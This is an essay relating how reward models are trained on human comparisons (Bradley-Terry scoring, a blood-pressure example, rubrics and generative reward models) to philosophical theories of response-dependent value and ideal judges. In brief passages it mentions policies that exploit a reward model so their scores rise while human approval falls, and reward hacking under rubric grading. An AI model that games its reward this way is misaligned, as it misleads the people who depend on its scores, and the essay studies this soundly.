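# What reward models track when trained on human judgements, and how to specify the judging subject

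## What a reward model is, and what it means for value to depend on a judge

A reward model is a neural network that scores an AI system's outputs in place of a human judge. Developers train it on human judgements, usually about which of two outputs is better, then use its scores to train the AI system or to choose among the system's outputs. Reward models are central to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which companies use to shape how language models answer people.

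Philosophers have long discussed a similar idea, called response-dependence, on which a thing has some property if and only if a certain subject would respond to it in a certain way under certain conditions. The usual example is colour. On this view, a tomato is red because it would look red to people with normal sight in daylight. Some philosophers extend the account to value. David Lewis, for example, held that values are roughly what we are disposed to value under ideal conditions. Developers train a reward model on human responses and then apply it to cases that no human has judged, which raises the question of how its scores relate to value, whether or not value depends on responses.

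### From comparisons to scores

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that a pharmacy machine has twice shown their blood pressure as 150/95, and asks whether they need to do anything. The chatbot could answer accurately and bluntly that this is high, that untreated high blood pressure raises the risk of a stroke, and that they should book an appointment soon to have it confirmed. Or it could give the reassuring but slightly wrong answer that nerves often push a reading up, that this one is only a little above normal, and that the next check-up will be soon enough. The second answer is right about nerves, but 140/90 is a common threshold for high blood pressure in a clinic, and the next check-up may be a year away.

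Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect comparisons from human raters and train a reward model on those comparisons. Finally, they have the language model produce answers, score the answers with the reward model, and adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Engineers call the language model being adjusted the policy.

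Each comparison starts from a prompt, such as the question about blood pressure. The developers generate two answers and a rater picks the better one. What "better" means depends on the instructions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta did this for its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators saw the character's description, the conversation so far and two replies, and ranked the replies by how engaging they were. The team filtered the pairs by differences in length and number of emojis, because a reward model easily learns to rely on such surface features. Raters can also rank longer lists. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, they ranked four to nine answers per prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 comparisons. These comparisons overlap heavily. Lambert explains that the reward model overfit when they were shuffled into the training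 data as if they were unrelated, so OpenAI's researchers grouped them by prompt.

To turn comparisons into scores, developers usually rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a positive strength p and sets the chance that a judge prefers A to B at p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). If we write each strength as e^r, where the score r can be any number, the formula becomes:

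P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose a reward model scores the reassuring answer 1.2 and the blunt answer 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the scores imply about a 69% chance that a rater will prefer the reassuring answer.

The scores come from a modified language model. A pretrained language model, called the base model, ends in a layer that turns its internal state into probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers replace that layer with a scoring head, a linear function that maps the internal state at the last token of the answer to a single number. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives examples ranging from 350 million to 70 billion parameters, with the larger ones generally performing better on new cases.

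Training then lowers the following quantity, the loss, averaged over all the comparisons:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen answer) − r(rejected answer))

With the scores above, the loss is 0.37 when a rater picks the reassuring answer and 1.17 when a rater picks the blunt one. Each comparison also pushes the two scores apart if the rater picks the higher-scored answer, and together if the rater picks the other. The size of the push equals the probability the model gave to the opposite choice, which is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second. If 69 in every 100 raters choose the reassuring answer, these pushes balance at a gap of 0.8. The gap is therefore an estimate of how often people would pick one answer over the other. The truth of the advice about blood pressure is not an input to the calculation. If most raters prefer reassuring answers, the reward model that best predicts their choices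 will score those answers higher.

Only the gap between scores matters, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 imply the same 69%. Because raters compare answers to the same prompt, the loss would not change if every answer to the blood pressure question gained ten points while every poem's score stayed the same. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) advises against reading a raw score as an absolute utility. It recommends testing a reward model on comparisons held back from training, on the accuracy of its probabilities and on the behaviour it produces downstream. It adds that the Bradley-Terry model is a convenient approximation and does not imply that human values are literally single numbers. A rater may find one answer far better or barely better than another, but most developers keep only which answer the rater preferred. Meta's Llama 2 team built the strength of preference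 into the loss as a margin that the score gap had to exceed, but by Llama 3 the gains had shrunk and the team removed the margin.

Developers use a finished reward model in several ways. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. In rejection sampling, the policy generates many answers to each prompt and developers fine-tune it on the best-scoring ones. They can also skip the training and show the user the top-scoring answer out of several. Nie and colleagues combined reinforcement learning with rejection sampling. They also trained a second preference model, which takes two replies together as input, and used it alongside the first when choosing which version to release, partly to catch policies that scored well only by exploiting the reward model. A policy's score can rise while human approval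 falls, a failure known as overoptimisation.

### What else supplies the reward in 2026

Human comparisons are now one source of reward among several. In mathematics and programming, a program can check an answer against a known solution or run tests on it, and developers use the result as the reward. For open-ended tasks, they often write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a particular prompt. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which an LLM judge (a language model that evaluates outputs in words or grades) answers yes or no on each criterion and a program combines the weighted verdicts into one number. A rubric for the blood pressure question might award five points for stating that the reading is high and deduct two for suggesting that it can wait. Training on checkable or rubric-graded tasks is now a standard stage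 in making a language model, according to *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026).

Laboratories differ in how much of the older method they have kept. DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it no longer uses reward models that output only a score. For tasks that are hard to check, it uses rubrics and a "generative" reward model, which reasons in text before grading. The same network writes the answers and grades them. DeepSeek says that this needs only a small set of human annotations. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA uses hidden tests to grade software, programs or LLM judges to grade instruction-following, and a generative reward model to grade ordinary chat. That reward model compares two replies under principles the developers supply. Cost explains part of the shift. Lambert puts one human comparison at about a dollar or more and a language model's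 judgement at less than a cent. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports over 100 million task attempts in four weeks of reinforcement learning. At a dollar each, human judgements of all of them would have cost over $100 million.

People still decide what counts as good, but at an earlier stage. *Rubricon* (2026) trained a model on health questions using machine-written rubrics, then graded it against rubrics written by experts. In each of these methods the score depends on someone's judgement, and the question of whose judgement it should be applies to rubrics as much as to comparisons.

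### Subject, response and conditions

The philosopher Mark Johnston introduced the term "response-dependent" in a 1989 paper on theories of value, but the comparison of value with colour is much older. John Locke separated primary qualities, such as shape, from secondary qualities, such as colour, which he took to be powers in objects to produce sensations in us. David Hume likened virtue and vice to sounds, colours, heat and cold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Response-Dependence* gives a general schema for such accounts, stated there for moral properties of actions. Applied to value it reads:

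x is valuable if and only if S would have response R to x in conditions C

S is the judging subject, which might be one person, everybody, or some imagined being. R might be a feeling, a desire or a belief. C covers the circumstances in which S responds. In the familiar case of colour, x is red if and only if x would look red to people with normal sight in good light. The word "would" matters because a tomato in a closed cupboard is red even though nobody can see it. It would look red if someone carried it into the daylight. A response-dependent account does not make every response correct, since someone who sees the tomato under a blue lamp can be wrong about its colour.

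The schema can't show that something depends on a judge if C means "whatever it takes for S to be right". A shape is circular if and only if a perfect detector of circles, in perfect conditions for detecting them, would believe it circular, but this doesn't make circularity depend on anyone's beliefs. Similarly, an answer about blood pressure is accurate if and only if a doctor who never makes medical mistakes would call it accurate, but this doesn't make its accuracy depend on doctors. Pettit (2005), in *Response-Dependence Theories*, therefore requires that we be able to specify the conditions independently of the guarantee they are supposed to give.

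A developer who collects comparisons specifies S, R and C, knowingly or not. At Meta, S was a group of trained annotators, R was ranking one reply as more engaging, and C was a screen with a character description and a set of instructions. Such conditions affect the judgements. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that raters judge under time pressure and in a particular culture, and that a rater may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Meta's choices are reasonable for building chat characters, but as a theory of value they would imply that the better reply just is the one those annotators found more engaging, which hardly anyone would accept.

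### Tracking and constituting

Even a true "if and only if" statement leaves open which side explains the other. In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates and Euthyphro agree that an act is pious exactly when the gods love it. Socrates holds that the gods love the act because it is pious. Their love then tracks piety, meaning that it varies with a property the act has independently of their love, and it can only be evidence of that property. Euthyphro holds that the act is pious because the gods love it, so their love constitutes its piety, in the sense of making it pious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* explains how the philosopher Crispin Wright turned this contrast into a test.

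Wright asks whether someone who understands the concept can know, without further investigation, that judgements match the facts under the stated conditions. Those conditions must have real content and must not presuppose any facts about the property. There must also be no better explanation of the match than that the judgements settle the facts. Red meets these requirements. Anyone who understands the word knows that red things are the ones that people with normal sight judge red in ordinary light, and we can describe ordinary light without knowing what colour anything is.

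Shape fails the test. To judge by eye whether a surface is square, an observer has to look from several angles, and this only works if the shape stays the same between looks, which already assumes that the surface has a shape. Several observers looking at once could avoid this problem. The more serious problem is that measurements with a ruler and protractor take precedence over judgements by eye, and people learned from experience that careful looking and careful measuring agree. Judgements by eye therefore track squareness rather than determine it. Pain fails the last part of the test, because the better explanation of why people are reliable about their own pain is that they feel it directly, not that their judging creates it.

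Creating the conditions for a judgement can also change what is being judged. Suppose a red chameleon is sitting on a green carpet in a dark room. If its colour depends on how it would look in good light, it counts as green, because it would turn green when someone switched on the light. Wright avoids this by restricting the claim to cases where the conditions already hold, so it doesn't apply to the dark room. Something similar can happen with value. A patient who has studied stroke statistics until fully informed may no longer be comforted by a gentle answer, and so may be a poor guide to what comforts the patient who asked.

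Pettit describes a position between those of Socrates and Euthyphro. On this view, "red" names a physical property, such as the way a surface reflects light, and human responses determine which physical property it names. That property causes things to look red, as we ordinarily think, even though people with different eyes would have given the word a different meaning. Applied to value, this view would let human approval determine what "good" refers to without making anything good.

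Wright doubted that moral value could pass his test. His example is the judgement that somebody's remark was culpably insensitive. Wright argued that a reliable judge of this needs the right moral principles or sentiments, as well as the facts, close attention and sound logic. Requiring the right principles or sentiments assumes moral facts before the judge has given a verdict, and comes close to guaranteeing that the verdict is correct. The objection is strongest against accounts whose judging subject is a virtuous person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists two alternatives that avoid this circularity, people as they actually are and people idealised in ways that we can describe without moral terms. Defenders of these alternatives have to explain why those people's responses should have authority over what is good.

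The blood pressure answers have both kinds of property. Whether a reading of 150/95 calls for an appointment depends on what such pressure does to the body, and a rater can be right or wrong about that. Whether an answer is reassuring depends on how a worried reader would take it, and readers' responses are plausibly what make it reassuring or not. A rater who picks the "better" answer combines both judgements in one choice, and the loss uses only that choice. The scores can therefore track raters' choices closely on any theory of value, but whether they also track value depends on how the choices relate to it.

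A defender of the response-dependent account can fairly reply that a rater who preferred the reassuring answer was in the wrong conditions, because she did not know the threshold for high blood pressure. We can easily fix this by giving her the medical facts, which we can state without deciding which answer is better. It is harder to correct a mistake about how much comfort is worth when it comes with a weaker warning. If we require a rater who weighs the two correctly, the conditions already assume which answer is better, which was Wright's complaint. Accepting any well-informed rater avoids this problem, but well-informed raters may weigh comfort differently, and the defender then has to specify which of them is S.

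## How dispositional theories specify the judge, the response and the conditions

In the 1989 symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value*, Michael Smith, David Lewis and Mark Johnston discuss how to specify the subject, the response and the conditions when the property is value. All three connect what is valuable with what people would value. Lewis bases this connection on human psychology alone, whereas Smith and Johnston think it also needs reason.

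### Lewis's five questions

In *Dispositional theories of value* (1999, reprint), Lewis defines a value as something of the appropriate category that we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. This raises five questions: what valuing is, which category is appropriate, which conditions are ideal, who "we" are, and what kind of truth the definition is.

Lewis takes valuing something to be desiring to desire it. A smoker who craves a cigarette but wishes she didn't desires it without valuing it. A man too exhausted to want his friends' company may still value it, because he wants to want it. Lewis rejected defining R as a belief that the thing is good. His reason, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that if valuing were just believing, nothing in the concept would explain why valuing is a favourable attitude. Such a definition also wouldn't help anyone who didn't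 already understand "good".

For Lewis, only things that people can desire can be values, and people desire possibilities, including possibilities about themselves. A mother can therefore value her own child's safety as well as the safety of children in general. Lewis called aims like the mother's for her own child egocentric, but Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, points out that he did not mean selfish. Concern for one's family, country or the whole planet also counts as egocentric.

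Conditions are ideal when a person imagines the thing as fully and accurately as possible. Someone who wonders whether a solitary life is valuable should imagine what years of living alone would be like, including the long evenings and the illnesses, and see whether she wants to want that life. Sobel (2009) notes in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that this requires an accurate imagination but not knowledge of every truth.

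Lewis thinks that a speaker who calls something a value makes the strongest true claim she can about what "we" are disposed to value. She first means that all human beings are disposed to value it. If that turns out to be false, she can fall back on people alive today, then on herself and the person she is talking to, and finally on herself alone. Her claim becomes relative to a group only if people turn out to differ. Andy Egan later developed a theory for subjects who do not converge. Nolan cites Lewis's own label for his position, "subjectivism with bells and whistles".

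Lewis regards the definition as analytic (true because of what "value" means), though not obviously so. His evidence is that when we investigate values, we ignore the possibility that they differ from what we are disposed to value. He thinks we ignore it because there is no such possibility. But he calls the definition only equivocally analytic, because our ordinary concept of value is imprecise and the definition is true on some ways of making it precise.

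Svavarsdóttir (2020), in *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value*, doubts that we do ignore it. Someone may care a lot about keeping the house spotless and yet doubt that spotlessness has great value. Lewis could reply that this person wants a spotless house without wanting to want one, but the reply fails if the person is quite content to care about it. Svavarsdóttir concludes that Lewis has not shown that his theory captures our ordinary concept, though the theory might still work as a proposal for reforming that concept.

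### Smith's three propositions, and Johnston's alternative

Smith comes to dispositions through a puzzle about moral judgement. He finds each of these propositions plausible:

1. A judgement such as "it is right that I visit my sick neighbour" expresses a belief.
2. Someone who makes this judgement necessarily has a motivating reason to act on it, though other reasons may outweigh it.
3. A motivating reason consists partly of a desire.

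Together, the three claims imply a necessary link between a belief and a desire. Yet the two seem to be separate states, since a person can believe something about the world and not want to do anything about it. Many philosophers therefore reject one of the claims. A. J. Ayer, R. M. Hare and Simon Blackburn deny that moral judgements express beliefs. Philippa Foot and Peter Railton deny that moral judgements are necessarily linked to motivation, and attribute the motivation to moral education. John McDowell holds that a belief can motivate someone without a separate desire.

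Smith keeps all three by changing what the belief is about. On his analysis, an act is right if and only if the agent would desire to do it if she deliberated according to certain principles of reason. One candidate is a principle of limited altruism, on which the fact that an act would relieve someone's pain counts in favour of doing it. A woman who thinks it right to visit her neighbour then has an ordinary belief that she would desire to go if she reasoned well. If she has no desire to go, she lacks a desire that she believes good reasoning would give her, and Smith calls this irrational. The link in the second proposition is therefore a requirement of reason, which people can fail to meet. Despair or exhaustion can leave someone unmoved by what she judges best, just as it can stop her from drawing an obvious inference.

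Foot had asked why anyone should think that morality is a matter of reason. Etiquette requires you to answer a third-person letter in the third person, whatever you want, but nobody thinks it irrational to ignore this rule. She saw nothing wrong with people who simply love justice, as the citizens of Leningrad loved their city during the siege. Smith replies that a citizen of Leningrad would not think a Berliner mistaken for loving Berlin, because upbringing explains both attachments. If caring about justice were like that, we could dislike a man who cared only for himself, but we could not think him mistaken. Smith infers that when we disapprove of him, we assume there are reasons that would move any rational creature.

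This argument concerns what we take moral requirements to be. Smith accepts that the principles he needs may not exist. If they don't, every judgement that an act is right would be false unless we settled for a weaker concept of rightness. Lewis thought that counting the disposition to value genuine values as part of rationality only changed the terminology. Smith answers that without this appeal to reason, calling someone malignant would be like saying that he comes from Berlin.

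Johnston appeals to reason more directly, proposing that something is a value if and only if there is substantive reason to value it. Imagining a famine in full detail might leave a person so numb that she no longer wants to want to relieve it. By Lewis's definition, her response would count against the value of relief, but Johnston can say that her numbness is no reason to stop valuing it. However, "reason to value" is itself an evaluative notion, so Johnston gives up Lewis's aim of explaining value in purely psychological terms.

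### Firth's ideal observer

Roderick Firth described a much more demanding judge in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952). According to his formula, which Ben-Moshe quotes in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, saying that something has an ethical property means that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way under certain conditions. The observer need not exist. Firth based its traits on how people ordinarily criticise moral judges, for example as ignorant or biased.

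Firth's ideal observer knows every non-ethical fact. If it also knew the ethical facts, it could report them, and its reactions would not settle anything. Limiting its knowledge to the relevant facts would mean deciding beforehand which facts are morally relevant. Firth also makes the observer "omnipercipient", able to imagine all these facts at once as vividly as if perceiving them. Knowledge alone may not be enough, because a person may know that a famine killed a million people and feel very little. Lewis similarly requires full imagination, but only of the thing the person is considering.

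Firth's observer is disinterested, meaning it has no stake in any particular person or thing. It can care about children, but not about one child because the child is its own. It is also dispassionate. It feels no jealousy, personal love or other emotion towards particular individuals, although it must have some feelings or it would not react to anything. Lewis did not want such a judge, and Nolan quotes his complaint that a universalistic ethics is "a betrayal of our particular affections". To judge a father who rescues his own child before a stranger's, Lewis would consult people who have such attachments. Firth's observer has none, and whether it would approve depends on how it reacts to attachments in others.

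Firth adds that the observer is consistent, so it reacts the same way to similar acts, and that it is otherwise a normal human being. The normality requirement is important because a well-informed and consistent observer could still enjoy cruelty. Campbell (2018) addresses this by making the spectator rational and benevolent, with as few other traits as possible.

Firth's theory has the advantage of not mentioning "us". If two of Lewis's speakers have narrowed their claims to people like themselves, one can call an act good and the other can call it bad without contradiction. On Firth's account they are both talking about the same observers, so at most one of them is right. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) defends Firth's theory on these grounds. But the formula refers to *any* ideal observer, and two ideal observers might react differently. According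 to Ben-Moshe, Thomas Carson accepts that ideal observers may agree on only some moral questions, in which case only those questions have objectively correct answers.

Firth conceded that his specification of the ideal observer would amount to a "partial description of God". Critics ask how anyone could know what such a being would approve of. Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, replies that we can predict how a bat will behave without being able to echolocate. Firth was saying what rightness is, not telling people to imagine being omniscient whenever they make a decision. Kawall sees no reason to expect an omniscient observer's view of a white lie to vary with the weather on a planet of Alpha Centauri, though it is possible. Well-informed and admirable people such as Dorothy Day, who founded houses for the homeless during the Depression, did not treat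 such facts as morally relevant. This answer is good for familiar cases but weaker where vast knowledge might change someone's mind, for instance about the remote effects of a policy.

Ben-Moshe prefers a judge closer to ordinary people, Adam Smith's impartial spectator. We learn to see ourselves through the eyes of those who judge us. We then notice that they are sometimes misinformed or have a stake in the matter, so we imagine a spectator who is well informed and has no stake in it. At first this spectator may share the prejudices of its society. Ben-Moshe's example of someone who moved past such prejudices is John Newton, a captain of slave ships who became an abolitionist. Newton had lived among Africans and knew that much of what defenders of the slave trade said about them was false, and he could imagine what the people in his ships had felt. The account doesn't require omniscience,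 but it assumes that more information and sympathy will widen people's concern.

### Why the conditions may not guarantee the right answer

The example of the perfect circle detector showed why C must not mean "whatever it takes for S to be right". Such conditions also make a definition of value useless for working out what is valuable. If we define a right act as one that a perfect judge of rightness would approve of, we can't identify the judge without first knowing which acts are right.

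Lewis's conditions avoid this problem, since we can describe accurate imagination without saying what is valuable. Firth avoids it by restricting the observer's knowledge to non-ethical facts. Kawall also considers a version in which the observer is virtuous, and acknowledges that it needs an independent account of the virtues. Ben-Moshe admits that he builds impartiality into his judge because we already associate it with morality. He thinks this assumes little, because even slaveholders expect impartiality in disputes among themselves, and he does not assume at the outset that it must extend to everyone else.

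Michael Smith's account is at greater risk of violating the restriction. His conditions require the agent to deliberate by valid principles that lead from facts about her circumstances to evaluative truths. If these principles are valid only because their conclusions are true, the conditions guarantee the right answer in the way the restriction forbids. Smith therefore needs an independent test of validity. He suggests that moral reasons should be able to convince rational creatures as such, but this test is independent only if "rational" doesn't already mean "responsive to moral reasons".

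Some philosophers accept this circularity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of David Wiggins, who allows normative terms on both sides of the equation and uses it to show how our concepts fit together. That is a legitimate aim, and Johnston's account can serve it too. But someone who is unsure what is good cannot use such an equation to work out whose responses to consult.

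### If our dispositions had been different

Suppose human beings had been disposed to value cruelty, even after imagining it in full. Lewis's definition seems to imply that cruelty would then have been valuable. Lewis says that his theory does not quite imply this, but that it comes "too close for comfort". The implication disappears if we do what philosophers call rigidifying the definition, so that "we" refers to ourselves as we actually are. Whether cruelty would be valuable in the imagined world then depends on our own dispositions, not those of its inhabitants.

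But the inhabitants can rigidify too. When they talk about people as they actually are, they mean themselves, and they conclude that cruelty is valuable in every possible world, including ours. The two populations seem to disagree about cruelty, even though neither is wrong about its own dispositions. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons use this intuition of disagreement in their Moral Twin Earth argument. Lewis himself suspected that rigidifying makes the worry harder to express without removing it. Smith makes a similar complaint. A man who cares about justice may dislike the selfish person he could have been, but that selfish person would dislike him just as much. The fact that only one of them is actual does not show that the just man's attitude is better justified.

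*Revisionary Dispositionalism and Practical Reason* (Lillehammer, 2000) discusses a different problem, raised by Peter Vallentyne. If our ideal responses pick out the same attribute for all agents, at all times and in all possible worlds, that attribute looks like the objective moral property that realists believe in. Lillehammer replies that the account remains response-dependent as long as our responses determine which attribute it is, and we can say how they do so without presupposing the attribute. He seems to be right, but a response-dependent account can still leave us with no reason to prefer our own responses to those of the cruel population.

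Jeremy Koons bases a general objection on the contingency of our emotions. Morality is supposed to apply to every rational creature, but emotions differ even among human beings, ours might have been different, and other rational creatures need not share them. Koons concludes that moral truth can't depend on any emotion or desire, and he explicitly includes desires to desire, which are Lewis's candidate for R. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also argues that moral properties don't match up with particular emotions, because the same action may call for different responses in different contexts. Jesse Prinz answers this second point by treating blame as a range of emotions. For example, when someone violates what people see as the natural order, others feel disgust, while the person who did it feels shame. This explains how one moral property can go with several emotions,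 but Koons's first objection still applies because all of those emotions are contingent.

Smith can deny that the relevant response is contingent in a way that damages his theory. I may care about justice by accident, because I am rational by accident, but reason could still require every rational person to care about justice. He compares morality with arithmetic, which isn't arbitrary even though our answering "12" to "7 + 5" ultimately rests on dispositions we take for granted. The comparison helps only if people with different moral dispositions resemble people who get their sums wrong, which Koons would dispute.

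Lewis can accept the contingency instead. He granted that nothing may perfectly fit what people expect of values, so that strictly speaking there are none, but he thought that what we are disposed to value comes close enough to deserve the name. Koons assumes that morality must apply to every rational creature, and Lewis can reasonably ask why. A being with no capacity for sympathy could learn what human beings value and remain indifferent. If we are willing to call this being dangerous or repellent but not mistaken, the objection loses most of its force. Anyone who is sure that the being is mistaken will think Lewis's theory leaves out something important.

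### When ideal conditions change the judge or the case

The word "would" raises a different problem. To say that something is disposed to respond in a certain way seems to mean that it would do so if the conditions held. Lewis gives an example in *Finkish Dispositions* where this works. He and a certain disc are so disposed that, if they came together, the disc would cause in him a sensation of yellow. C. B. Martin had pointed out that the analysis can fail. A sorcerer might protect a fragile glass by standing ready to make it unbreakable the instant anyone struck it. The glass is fragile now, but it would not break if struck. Martin and Lewis call such a disposition finkish.

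Wright's chameleon, which would turn green as soon as someone switched on the light, has the same structure. Philosophers call this mistake the conditional fallacy. We commit it when we try to learn about a thing by asking what would happen in certain conditions, and overlook that those conditions would change it. In a theory of value, the conditions can change either the thing judged or the judge. Suppose a woman does not know whether she carries the gene for a disease. It may be good for her to take a test. If we ask what she would want for herself with full information, we get the wrong answer, because she would already know the result and have no use for the test.

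Railton's version of the theory avoids this. He asks what an idealised version of a person would want her actual self to want. The informed woman knows that her actual self is ignorant, so she can want that self to take the test. This works well when the adviser knows everything that matters about the person she is advising. Sobel describes a harder case, in which a person has to compare all the first kisses she might have. She would need to experience many of them, but after the first she could no longer respond as someone who had never kissed anyone would.

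Lewis's repair for finkish dispositions solves only some of these cases. Roughly, he says that the glass is fragile because it has a structure that would cause it to break if it were struck and kept that structure for long enough. We hold the structure fixed and so disregard the sorcerer. Similarly, we can hold a person's psychology fixed while she imagines an option, and so disregard the numbness that comes from imagining a famine for too long. This does not work for the first kiss, because the psychology we would have to hold fixed includes her inexperience, which experience removes.

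Lewis asks for imagination rather than experience, which helps because a middle-aged man can imagine being inexperienced again, at least to some extent, without becoming so. Sobel treats it as an open problem whether anyone can do this with complete accuracy. He accepts that if there is no coherent way to give a person an accurate forecast of all her options, theories that require one are in trouble.

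### Why idealise at all?

David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) questions whether these theories are entitled to ideal conditions. As Sobel summarises the argument, we may check a watch's battery before relying on it, because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the time were whatever the watch showed, we would have no reason to check. Similarly, it makes sense to give judges more information if they are trying to track values that exist independently of their responses. If their responses constitute value, Enoch sees no obvious reason to prefer informed responses to the ones they already have.

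A defender might point out that ideal conditions give more plausible verdicts. Enoch replies that adjusting a theory until its verdicts look right is ad hoc unless there is some further reason for the adjustment. A defender might also say that people trust their desires more when they have a clear idea of what they are choosing. Enoch thinks they do this because they implicitly believe in independent values and take a clear view to be a better guide to them. He concedes that someone who proposes to revise our ordinary understanding of value, as Lewis arguably does, can keep this practice and drop the belief behind it.

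Sobel, defending theories of what is good for a particular person, offers a reason for idealising that he thinks Enoch missed. A woman wants to marry her high school sweetheart, but they are incompatible and the marriage would be miserable. She wants the marriage she imagines, which isn't available. Giving her an accurate idea of the marriage ensures that her desire is for the real thing. What the marriage would be like is an independent fact, but it leaves open whether the marriage would be good for her. Sobel compares this to a careful ice cream tasting, where the organisers may vary the order of the flavours and have people cleanse their palates without having any view about which flavour the tasters ought to prefer.

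Enoch also claims that theories of this kind should favour actual desires by default, because their appeal lies in tying a person's good to the person as she is. Sobel answers that someone who has never tried butter pecan ice cream, but would love it, has no reason to feel alienated from it. Travellers happily ask local people which restaurants are good, even though the answers will give them new desires. Enoch disagreed in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

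Sobel's argument seems successful, but it justifies only some of the conditions that philosophers have proposed. It supports Lewis's requirement that the judge imagine accurately, and much of the knowledge that Firth gives his observer. It does not explain why the judge should be disinterested, since a father can have an accurate idea of both children's situations and still want to save his own child first. Dale Dorsey has argued that both sides overlook how different the roles of idealisation can be. Adam Smith's account, as Ben-Moshe presents it, offers a separate reason for impartiality. People want to deserve praise as well as to receive it, and this desire leads them to discount biased spectators. This reason starts from our actual psychology, as Enoch demands, but it applies only to people who have the desire and already think that bias makes praise less deserved.

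Lillehammer goes further and asks what gives conditions C their authority in theories on which our responses determine what we have reason to do. If C has authority in itself, then at least one normative fact does not depend on anybody's response. If C has authority because we would favour it in some further conditions C*, we can ask the same question about C*, and so on without end. Letting C* be C does not help, because someone who doubts whether full information makes people's responses authoritative will not be reassured to hear that fully informed people would think so. Sobel's argument gives a partial answer, because a person who wants something already has a stake in whether the thing is as she imagines it. But it would not satisfy someone who asks why desires should give anyone reasons at all.

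The same doubt can arise when someone considers his own life. A man who wonders whether his career deserves his devotion might learn that he would value it under ideal conditions and respond, "So what?" Svavarsdóttir suggests that, on a dispositional theory, the point of his question is to think the matter through and see how he responds. If so, he would no more want an oracle to tell him the answer than a reader would want to learn who the murderer is on the first page of a thriller.

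## What a human rating records

A rater chooses between two answers using a page of instructions, without the full information and unlimited time that philosophers can give an ideal judge. The reward model learns from the same label whatever she meant by her choice. If she picks the reassuring answer to a question about blood pressure, for example, she may be guessing what the company wants, reporting which answer she believes is more accurate, or saying how chatbots ought to treat worried people.

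### Three roles for raters

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that raters can play. Raters may extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. The designers then have no reason to keep a rating they disagree with. Raters may instead supply evidence about a fact or about what some community thinks, which the designers would be irrational to ignore. Or raters may have the authority to decide how the system should behave, because they represent the wider population. Their decision then gives the designers a reason to act, even if the designers disagree or there is no correct answer.

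The role affects every stage of collecting ratings. Applied to the blood pressure answers, Coyne's recommendations come out roughly as follows:

| Role | Whom to recruit | What to ask | How to check the ratings | How to read disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers do | Which answer fits company policy better? | Compare them with the designers' own labels or with each other | As error |
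| Evidence about facts | People with medical knowledge | Given what you know, which answer is more accurate? | Compare them with each other | As error, which a majority vote can reduce |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most patients find this answer too blunt? | Don't expect raters to agree | As information about how views are spread |
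| Authority | A random, representative sample | How should the chatbot weigh comfort against a clear warning? | Don't expect raters to agree with each other or with the designers | As a dispute that needs a fair procedure |

Developers have used all three roles, usually without saying so. Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension, because OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. They favoured applicants who agreed with them at least 75% of the time, and they used a chat room to answer raters' questions about difficult cases. Anthropic let the raters for an assistant it described in 2022 interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not select them for agreement, which looks more like gathering evidence. Coyne counts jury learning, a 2022 method for classifying toxic comments, as authority. In this method, the developer chooses which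 groups of raters should decide and in what proportions.

A company can't coherently treat raters both as an extension of its designers' judgement and as an authority that decides for the public. If it removes raters who disagree with its designers, the rest no longer speak for the public. If it still presents their ratings as the public's decision, it appears to share responsibility for a choice that it made alone. Coyne suspects that vague instructions partly explain why raters so often disagree. OpenAI, for example, told InstructGPT's raters to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", without saying whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own views.

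The appropriate role depends on the question. Raters should supply evidence when the answer doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, such as whether a chatbot has stated the right dose of a drug, or when it depends on what a community thinks, such as whether a word is offensive. If reasonable people persistently disagree and nothing independent settles the matter, Coyne recommends extension or authority. A company may reasonably choose its chatbot's tone on its own, but should seek public input on how the chatbot handles political controversies. Coyne therefore wants developers to collect separate ratings for separate qualities. For the blood pressure answers, they could ask doctors about accuracy and patients about tone. They would still have to decide how much each rating should count, and Coyne accepts that this decision needs a role of its own.

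Raters who give evidence about facts are tracking something that doesn't depend on them. Authority differs from constituting, because a jury's verdict gives the court a reason to act without making the defendant guilty. Similarly, a representative panel could settle how a chatbot should answer patients without making those answers good. Extension and authority are therefore compatible with any theory of value. Evidence about a community's views comes closest to a response-dependent account, since Coyne holds that in this case the community's beliefs or values constitute the standard.

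### Time, expertise and wording

Raters work quickly, whatever their role. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 people each judged 100 items for harmlessness and 100 for helpfulness. Each judgement took just under a minute on average, not counting long pauses. Explaining their reasoning aloud afterwards took about five minutes per item. They may have thought of some of these reasons only after judging, but a reward model trained on the labels alone receives none of them.

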